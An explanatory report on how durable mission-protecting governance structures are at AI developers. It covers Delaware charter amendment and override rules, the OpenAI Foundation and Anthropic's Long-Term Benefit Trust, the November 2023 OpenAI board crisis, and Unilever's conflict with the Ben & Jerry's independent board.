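# How durable are mission-protecting governance structures at AI developers? Amendment clauses, override clauses and the pressure of investors and staff

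## What mission-protecting structures are and how their rules can be changed

A mission-protecting governance structure is a legal arrangement that gives power over a company to a person or body (the mission guardian) with no claim on its profits, so that the company's stated mission can prevail when it conflicts with the owners' financial interests. Two leading AI developers have one. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a small group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors. Neither guardian runs the company from day to day, and both hold their power mostly in reserve for occasions such as when a lucrative model looks too dangerous to release. By then, investors and staff may have a lot of money at stake in its release. Whether the guardian's power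 survives depends partly on its resolve and partly on who can lawfully change the rules.

### Why anyone wanted a guardian

In an ordinary American startup, investors hold the power. Venture capital firms buy preferred shares, which carry extra privileges, and insist on board seats. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a group of these firms often ends up with most of the votes, which gives them a say over who runs the company and whether to sell it.

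When Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023, it objected that this default leaves the general public unprotected. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so every accountability mechanism pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can at least negotiate with a company, but the public cannot charge it for the harm it causes them (economists call such harm to third parties an externality). Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size before laws and norms caught up. It expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone, since it thought safety and revenue mostly helped each other there. This is a good argument against the default but a weaker one for trustees in particular, because having no shares makes people disinterested but does not make them well informed or brave.

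OpenAI, by contrast, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with a mission and no owners. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for the most advanced models, so they created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors. The legal scholar Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes the operating agreement presented to investors and employees when they joined, under which the mission's claims "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has instead controlled a different kind of company, OpenAI Group, which has the same mission as the Foundation according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

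A controlling nonprofit is a corporation whose own board guards the mission. Anthropic instead uses a trust, based on a contract called the Trust Agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the agreement, explains that this is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must serve a stated purpose rather than the named beneficiaries of an ordinary trust. Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of the company's shares, Class T, which has almost no investment value but carries the right to elect directors.

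### The parts of a company

Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs them. A corporation's founders file its charter, or certificate of incorporation, with the state. Section 102 of the Delaware Code requires the charter to state the company's purposes. The charter can also divide the stock into classes with different rights. Each share carries one vote by default. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter lets a charter give some shares more votes than others, in which case a "majority of the stock" means a majority of the votes.

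A board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove them with or without cause. Section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, also lets a charter give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. A trust like Anthropic's relies on this provision. It is an ordinary arrangement that venture capital firms also use to get their board seats.

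Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in their interests. Directors elected by a guardian owe this duty too. The guardian can choose and dismiss them, but it cannot simply tell them how to vote.

In a conventional corporation, directors owe this duty to the stockholders, which is awkward for a board that wants to give up revenue for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are therefore public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. It does not prescribe a particular balance. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary,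 sound judgment would approve". This test would protect a board that delays a risky product, and would nearly always protect one that ships it. Directors owe the public no duty on account of the named benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding may sue over the balance.

So the PBC form permits restraint but rarely compels it. Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding the Trust. It also worried Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, who told Frazier in 2025 that OpenAI had an enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit, and that its proposed move to a PBC would, by default, end that obligation.

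### How Delaware lets a company rewrite its charter

The default procedure for amending a Delaware corporation's charter is in section 242 of the Delaware Code's subchapter *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote, and the amendment passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote approve it. Because the total includes stock whose holders don't vote, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a class has the right to a separate vote, a majority of that class must also approve the amendment.

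Two features of this procedure favour a guardian. First, Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, notes that only the board can start it, so stockholders cannot amend a charter against the directors' will. Second, a class of shares votes separately on any amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights", whether or not the charter grants it a separate vote. A guardian whose shares carry little except the power to elect directors can therefore veto any amendment that would remove that power.

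The veto is narrow, though. In a 2024 case about Fox Corporation and Snap, the Delaware courts refused holders of Fox's non-voting shares a class vote when Fox shielded its officers from some damages claims, because the change did not take away any power, preference or special right of that class. By the same reasoning, a guardian would probably have a veto over losing its board seats but no class vote on a change to the company's purpose.

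A nonprofit guardian's own charter can also be amended. If the guardian is a Delaware nonstock corporation, which has no stockholders, a majority of its governing body can amend the charter unless the charter also requires members' approval. Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law does not restrain the board further, though charity law and state attorneys general may.

Any charter can require a supermajority, meaning a vote larger than a majority. Under Section 242, only that same supermajority can alter or repeal the clause that sets the requirement. Otherwise, holders of 51% of the votes could delete an 85% requirement and then proceed as they liked.

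Delaware has made it easier for a company to give up PBC status. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the votes of two thirds of its outstanding stock to delete its public benefit provisions, or to merge into a company without them. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) cut this to a majority, and the governor signed it on July 16, 2020. The current subchapter on PBCs contains no special vote for leaving, so the ordinary majority of section 242 applies. The same bill lowered the vote for becoming a PBC, which suggests that legislators wanted to make the form easier to adopt and accepted an easier exit as a tradeoff. A company can write the two-thirds rule into its own charter rather than rely on a statute that legislators can change.

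### Five ways a guardian can lose

A guardian's opponents can amend its rules, or reach the same result through a merger, a transfer of assets or a new entity. They can also use an override clause to end its power, or replace its members. Or they can leave its rights intact but make them too damaging to use.

The default rules protect a structure better against amendment than against other ways of changing it, at least where the guardian has its own class of stock. But amendment becomes easy if the guardian consents, which it may well do under pressure.

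The risk of bypass is easier to miss, because a clause that looks secure may cover only amendments. Under section 251, in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, a merger needs a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding stock, and the merger agreement may rewrite the surviving company's entire charter. Delaware judges treat each section of the corporate statute as independent, so a change the law allows by merger is valid even if an amendment with the same effect would have needed a larger vote.

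A dispute at The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, shows how literally Delaware courts read these clauses. The company's charter required two thirds of the votes "to amend or repeal" certain articles. In 2024 the board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation with a different charter. By statute the conversion needed only a majority, and the chief executive held about 49% of the votes. A stockholder sued, arguing that replacing the charter repealed it. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, ruled that a majority was enough. He relied on 35 years of cases in which small differences in wording decided the outcome. In 1989 a clause about altering or repealing rights gave preferred stockholders no vote on a merger. In 1992 a clause that added "or otherwise" still gave them no vote, but in 1998 one that said "whether by merger, consolidation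 or otherwise" did. Anyone judging a guardian's protection should look for that phrase or something equally explicit.

A company can also sell or transfer its assets. Under section 271 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, selling substantially all of them requires approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the outstanding stock, but moving them into a wholly owned subsidiary requires no stockholder vote unless the charter demands one. The subsidiary remains under the guardian's oversight after such a transfer, but that oversight could weaken if the subsidiary later sells shares to outsiders. All these manoeuvres need board approval, so a guardian that has chosen most of the directors is exposed mainly when those directors side with the company against it.

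An override clause lets some group end or set aside the guardian's power without the guardian's consent. Anthropic's original design included one, called a "failsafe", because the company thought such a novel structure would rarely be right the first time. It let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the Trust gained power.

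Using such a clause to end a guardian's power hurts the guardian's class, so it could trigger the class veto. A drafter can try to avoid this by making the power conditional from the start, so that the shares elect directors only until a stated supermajority votes to end the right. That vote then carries out the terms of the shares without altering them. A 2012 decision that Fioravanti cites supports this approach. The court held that a conversion of shares which merely gave effect to an existing right was not a "change" of the kind the charter restricted.

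The 2023 clause is out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Under the new rules, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Replacement changes the people who run a structure without changing its rules. Anthropic chose its first trustees, who were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Outsiders would find it hard to capture such a body quickly, but over several years its membership can shift towards people management likes. Directors can be replaced too. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, the OpenAI nonprofit has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors but a "non-exclusive" right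 to fire them. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors gives it less control if someone else can dismiss them.

Finally, a guardian can have formal authority, meaning the legal right to take a decision, and still give way to people with leverage, meaning the ability to make a lawful decision too damaging to keep. Staff can leave, and investors or suppliers can withhold money or computing power. Amendment clauses offer no defence against this pressure. OpenAI's board faced it in November 2023, when nearly 670 of 700 employees threatened to resign, by Fan and Nguyen's count, and the chief executive it had dismissed was back within days.

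### Counting to 100

Suppose a company has 100 votes outstanding, and a clause lets stockholders end the guardian's power with *T* votes. The blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can prevent this, is then 100 − *T* + 1.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 51 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| 85% | 85 | 16 |

The Trade Desk's chief executive had about 49 of every 100 votes, so he needed two more for a majority. Under the two-thirds rule he would have needed 18 more, which is over a third of the votes held by everyone else.

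Suppose the override needs 85% of the votes. Out of 100 votes, the founders hold 20, employees hold 10, a cloud company that sells the developer its computing power holds 20, and financial investors hold 50. The guardian has none, because its shares only elect directors. If the guardian wants to hold back a profitable model and the founders agree, the override can get at most 80 votes and fails. If the founders want the release, the guardian needs 16 votes from the other shareholders to block the override. The employees have only 10, and their shares will rise if the model ships. The cloud company has enough votes to block the override, but it earns money when customers use the model. The financial investors bought their shares for a return. All 100 votes may well go against the guardian, in which case an 85% threshold protects it no better than a bare majority would.

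A two-thirds rule would protect the guardian better if a charity committed to the mission held 34 of the 100 votes, because the charity could block an override by itself. The threshold determines how many votes the guardian needs on its side. Whether it has them depends on who owns the stock and what those owners would lose by supporting it. The founders can use their 20-vote veto for the guardian, leave it unused, or use it against the guardian. If the override clause were in the charter and the holders of the other 80 votes wanted to abolish it, section 242 would require the same 85% vote, so the founders could keep the clause in place.

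Ownership can also shift without any change to the clause. If the company sells new shares carrying another 100 votes to pay for data centres, the total rises to 200, an override needs 170 votes, and blocking one takes 31. The founders still have 20, so they can no longer block an override alone. If the board runs out of authorised shares to sell, section 242 makes it fairly easy to create more. For a class listed on a stock exchange, the increase generally passes if more votes are cast for it than against.

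## The test of November 2023: OpenAI's board removes its chief executive and takes him back

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. No other body charged with protecting a leading AI developer's mission has openly used its strongest power against the wishes of investors and staff. An unusual amount is known about the episode because most of the people involved testified under oath when Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit. Musk lost the case in May 2026.

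### What the board could lawfully do

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., governed both the nonprofit and a for-profit subsidiary that raised the money and sold the products. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation, excerpted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), restrict it to charitable purposes and rule out private gain. The nonprofit had no stockholders, so the board chose its own members.

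Microsoft, the largest investor, had neither a seat nor a vote on the board. Investors and employees had joined under an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of profit. A notice in the agreement warned investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation.

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president, who also chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so the outsiders could not remove the chief executive unless an insider joined them.

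Sutskever, unlike the outside directors, owned a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion when he testified in 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). A board that protects a mission is supposed to have no claim on the profits, but this one could act only with the vote of a member who had a very large stake. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

The decision to remove the chief executive was an ordinary one for a nonprofit board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is among such a board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but on this point he described standard practice.

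### How four directors came to act

For at least a year, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony, he said this had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam." Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk, was one of those who left in 2023.

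After Sutskever told the outside directors his concerns, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

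Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. It did not occur to Sutskever to speak to the other people whose experiences he described. The memo included an allegation about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

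The outside directors also had complaints. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), records her explanation that a pattern of behaviour led to the dismissal, rather than a single act. Another complaint was that Altman had not been candid with the board about his interest in an OpenAI startup fund. He told the jury that he never received money from the fund and had not been trying to deceive the board.

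These complaints about honesty bear on the conflict between mission and profit because the part-time directors relied on Altman for information. If they could not believe him, they could not judge whether a model was safe to release. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

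### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes the decision as unanimous among the four.

The directors told Altman on Friday that they were removing him. By his account, they said he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) repeated the phrase about candour and added that his lack of it had hindered the board's ability to do its job, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay on as an executive. He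 resigned that day, and by evening director of research Jakub Pachocki and two others had also left, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

By Saturday the directors were talking to Altman about coming back. Fan and Nguyen cite reports that pressure from investors and employees had led the board to want both men back. Meanwhile Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had his lawyers draw up papers for a new company that Altman's team could join.

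That weekend the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

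On Sunday the bargaining was about who would sit on the board. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. The messages also mention that Murati had rehired Altman, so the board's interim chief executive had apparently tried to reverse its decision. The directors then issued a statement that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission, and Murati told Nadella she was not signing it. That night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, as long as he did not have his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work).

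On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, and OpenAI staff sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless it reinstated the two men and every director resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees. An early count put the signatures at nearly 670, but Field puts the final figure at more than 750. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a total staff of 770, so about 97% signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and early that morning Murati cited his signature to a Microsoft executive as a sign that the board was close to resigning.

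OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late on Tuesday, and on Wednesday, November 22, Altman and Brockman returned as chief executive and president. Neither got his board seat back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Taylor and Summers were to oversee an independent investigation of the dismissal.

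The old directors formally appointed the new ones, as Taylor later testified, but they did not choose them freely. Altman and others at OpenAI had asked Nadella about candidates. GeekWire reports that he objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Nadella told the court that the board could have ignored him. Legally it could have, but the old directors were in a poor position to reject candidates whom Microsoft and Altman both liked.

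### The 2024 review and the later testimony

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. On March 7, 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced the results, The New York Times revealed that Murati had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal (summarised in Isaac, 2024). Until then, most of the staff who had signed the letter below her name had no way of knowing this.

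OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions the next day. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to dismiss him. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board when the summary was published.

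The committee that commissioned this review existed because of the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason for caution. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had never told the public what really happened, and a summary does leave little to check.

The directors' own testimony, though, supports the lawyers' account of the process. Toner confirmed that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, had not retrieved their personnel files, and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

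The finding about safety is harder to reconcile with the testimony. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that board members cited concerns about safety protocols among their key reasons for wanting Altman gone. McCauley's worry about oversight was also, indirectly, a worry about safety. Both accounts are probably right in that no dangerous product prompted the dismissal, but the directors thought they could not protect the mission under a chief executive they did not believe.

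### What the law settled and what it could not

The board won on the legal question. No court reversed Altman's dismissal, and the people who wanted him back did not act as if one might. Microsoft offered him a job, and the staff told the directors that they were incompetent and should resign, which presupposes that the directors held the power.

With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority and could lawfully have kept Altman out indefinitely. They gave way because they came to believe that keeping him out would leave them in control of very little.

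The staff's threat to leave was the most direct pressure. OpenAI's main asset was a few hundred people who knew how to build its models, and whom no charter could compel to stay. Threatening to resign is easy, and staff often have good reasons not to follow through, but Microsoft had promised all of them jobs under the same leaders, doing the same kind of work. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". The number of signatures also made the threat more credible, since nobody who left would have left alone.

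The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale is often given as the reason so many employees signed the letter threatening to leave, and it certainly gave them a reason to want Altman back quickly. But it may not have made their threat more believable, because a mass departure would have destroyed the value of the same shares. Without Microsoft's offer of jobs, the directors might reasonably have guessed that employees waiting to sell their shares would stay.

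Microsoft was in a strong position because it had much less to lose than the board. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. Days after the dismissal, Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them." He told the jury that he had been reassuring customers that their services would continue even if OpenAI disappeared. But the computing power and the licence also meant that Microsoft could carry on with the work if the board held out. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as wanting to "hang on to the band."

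Nadella still preferred that OpenAI survive, and said a mass departure would have been very bad for Microsoft too. McCauley thought he seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, but he denied demanding it. His job offer put pressure on the board whether or not he demanded anything.

The offer also took away the board's last resort, which was to let the company be destroyed. A board that is truly prepared to do that is hard to pressure by threatening the company's collapse. During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her remark became notorious, but it is a defensible statement of the nonprofit's position, because the articles committed OpenAI to making sure that AGI benefits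 humanity and did not require the company to exist.

Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in this case. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, destroying OpenAI would no longer have stopped anything, because the same people would have built the same models for a company with no nonprofit above it. Even a director who cared only about the mission therefore had a reason to give in. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the mission.

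The executives had a less visible form of leverage, because a part-time board needs someone to run the company. The directors chose Murati, whose complaints had helped persuade them to remove Altman, but she would not defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati was not interested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati thought the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart."

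The board offered only one sentence about candour as its explanation, while Altman and Brockman readily gave their side. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

### Was the power hollow, or did the board misuse it?

The pessimistic reading is that formal authority over an AI company is worth little once the staff and the main investor oppose its use. The board had clear legal power, a stable majority, a long written case and an operating agreement that had warned everyone in advance, but it still lost in less than a week. Microsoft could have hired the whole company however tactfully the board had acted. Toner and McCauley came to a similar view, arguing in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

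Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it." Altman stayed, while the directors most worried about safety left, as did several leading researchers. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. During 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Campbell's own team. It is hard to know how much of this the dismissal caused. Campbell had already seen the company become more commercial over her years there, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

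A more hopeful reading is that the fault lay with this particular board. The directors relied on second-hand evidence and did not hear Altman's side. They appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would support them publicly, and they surprised Microsoft, a partner the company depended on. They also badly misjudged the staff: Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way." Their worst mistake was to say almost nothing, even though they had a 52-page memo. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer from them and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. If Murati had told the company on Friday afternoon that she herself had raised the concerns about Altman, the weekend might have gone very differently.

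This argument is persuasive up to a point, but the directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever believed that Altman would have defeated the plan if he had heard of it. Altman got the decision reversed in five days even though it had taken him by surprise, which suggests Sutskever was right. Hearing Altman's side first, or consulting Microsoft, would have given him that time before the decision. The board faced a real dilemma, because a fair process would have warned Altman, while acting without warning lost it the trust of everyone it needed. The directors' silence after the announcement is much harder to defend, because they no longer needed surprise, although they may have wanted to protect the people who had confided in them.

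Some people think the board did better than its reputation. It bargained until the end, and the staff did not get everything they demanded in their letter.

| What the staff letter demanded | What happened |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman reinstated | Both returned as executives, without board seats |
| All directors resign | Three of the four left, and D'Angelo stayed |
| Bret Taylor as a lead independent director | Taylor became chair |
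| Will Hurd as a lead independent director | Larry Summers joined instead |

The directors got an investigation, which the letter had not asked for. They also left the nonprofit's legal control intact. That deserves some weight, because the winners could have pressed to abolish a structure that had nearly wrecked the company, and the nonprofit still controls OpenAI's business today. For about three and a half months, OpenAI's chief executive was not on the board that supervised him.

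But the gains did not last long. Altman was back on the board by March 2024, after an investigation found no need to remove him. The board kept its powers, but Microsoft's chief executive had helped to vet the new directors who held them. If the aim was to preserve a board that could intervene in a later crisis, the settlement formally achieved it. It is unknown whether the present directors would ever use those powers against Altman, and they have good reason to be wary, since most of the directors who removed him in 2023 lost their seats.

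On balance, the evidence supports a mixture of the first two readings. The directors' mistakes explain why opposition formed so fast and was nearly unanimous, and Microsoft's offer explains why the board could not wait for it to fade. A better-prepared board might have kept a third of the staff and most of its own appointees, and could perhaps have run a smaller OpenAI with them, though it would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

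### What would settle the question

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. The times at which employees signed the letter would help show why they signed. If most of them signed before they knew about the Microsoft jobs, their main motive was anger at the board, which better explanations might have prevented. If signatures surged afterwards, the offer mattered more. Microsoft's internal messages could show whether it was ready to hire 770 people or was mainly trying to force a settlement. WilmerHale's interview notes would show how strong the case against Altman was, and so whether publishing it would have won anyone over.

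The best evidence that the board won something would be its successors' conduct. Even one case in which the new directors overruled Altman on an important matter, and the decision held, would be strong evidence, though the public might never learn of it.

The board dismissed a popular founder, which is about the most provocative thing a guardian can do. Employees might react quite differently to a board that delayed a model for six months and explained why, and some might even take its side. That one week also provides no evidence of how often a guardian gets its way quietly, because there is no crisis to study when a chief executive drops a plan to avoid a fight with the board.

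## Other companies where a guardian met the owners: Ben &amp; Jerry's, DeepMind, xAI and Novo Nordisk

OpenAI's crisis lasted less than a week, so it offers little evidence about how a guardian fares over decades. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, has had a guardian since 2000, and its owners have bypassed it in several ways. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked for a protective structure and never got it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI began with a legal commitment to public benefit but later dropped it. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, a foundation with most of the votes replaced much of the board against the directors' wishes.

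### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it with a progressive social mission. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in April 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever (2000) announced an offer worth $326 million. To win the deal, Unilever accepted a subsidiary board it would not control.

The merger agreement, which Cohen later filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), set up a board of 11. Seven were independent "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. An outside firm, Meadowbrook Lane, named two more, Unilever named one, and the chief executive held the last seat. As sole shareholder, Unilever had to elect the candidates put forward by the directors of each class. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the Class I directors requested it in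 writing.

Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority of the board reasonably thought the action inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled everything else, including finance, operations and final approval of the annual business plan. It also appointed the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board. The board therefore had a contractual veto over certain decisions in a business that Unilever ran, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 could dismiss the chief executive.

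This worked for about 20 years, or at least caused no public dispute. The directors say they blocked the chief executive's 2008 proposal to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, add that tensions were frequent and the directors sometimes considered suing.

### The licence decision and the transfer

In May 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. In July Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its products in Israel since the late 1980s. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a sentence to the announcement saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this and complained to NBC News. Israeli law also made the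 arrangement difficult, because a company selling in Israel could not refuse to sell in the settlements.

Whether the board had the power to do this is debatable. Fried and Reiter think it went beyond the historical mission, which the company's articles call "nonpartisan" and which had centred on matters such as sustainable farming and charity. But the merger agreement allowed the mission to evolve consistently with its history, and it expressly covered trademark licences. The parties settled before any court decided the point. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes he writes about.)

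Unilever bore most of the cost. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a very short period, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months and almost $1 billion in divestments. Neither market-value figure isolates the damage done by the board, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time and rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. The divestments are easier to attribute to the licence decision, since the states gave it as their reason.

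In June 2022, before the old licence had run out, Unilever transferred the Israeli business to Zinger to settle a lawsuit he had brought. He received the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand and could sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The board could stop a licence, but its veto applied to actions "by the CEO". Unilever made this deal itself, and the board had no practical way to stop its owner from disposing of the business.

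The board sued in July and asked for an injunction. In the merger agreement, both sides had accepted that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction. Judge Andrew Carter nevertheless refused one in August because the company had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to Just Food. By then Unilever regarded the sale as complete.

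The two sides settled in December 2022, and Zinger kept the business. Unilever promised to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission, which restated powers the directors already had on paper. It also promised to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

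The settlement did not last. Unilever refused Mittal's first choice of charities, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the directors jointly filed a brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). It alleges that a Unilever executive told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him if its members did not change. Unilever denies censorship and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

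These are one side's allegations, but the agreement gave Unilever the means to apply such pressure. Unilever chose the chief executive, so the board's veto depended on cooperation from a manager whose job Unilever controlled. It also funded the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity whose trustees included some of the independent directors. After the first ten years, the agreement let Unilever stop paying if the charity's activities ceased to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". It stopped in June 2025, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The directors reply that Unilever had demanded no audit in the previous 24 years and that the one it then demanded found no wrongdoing.

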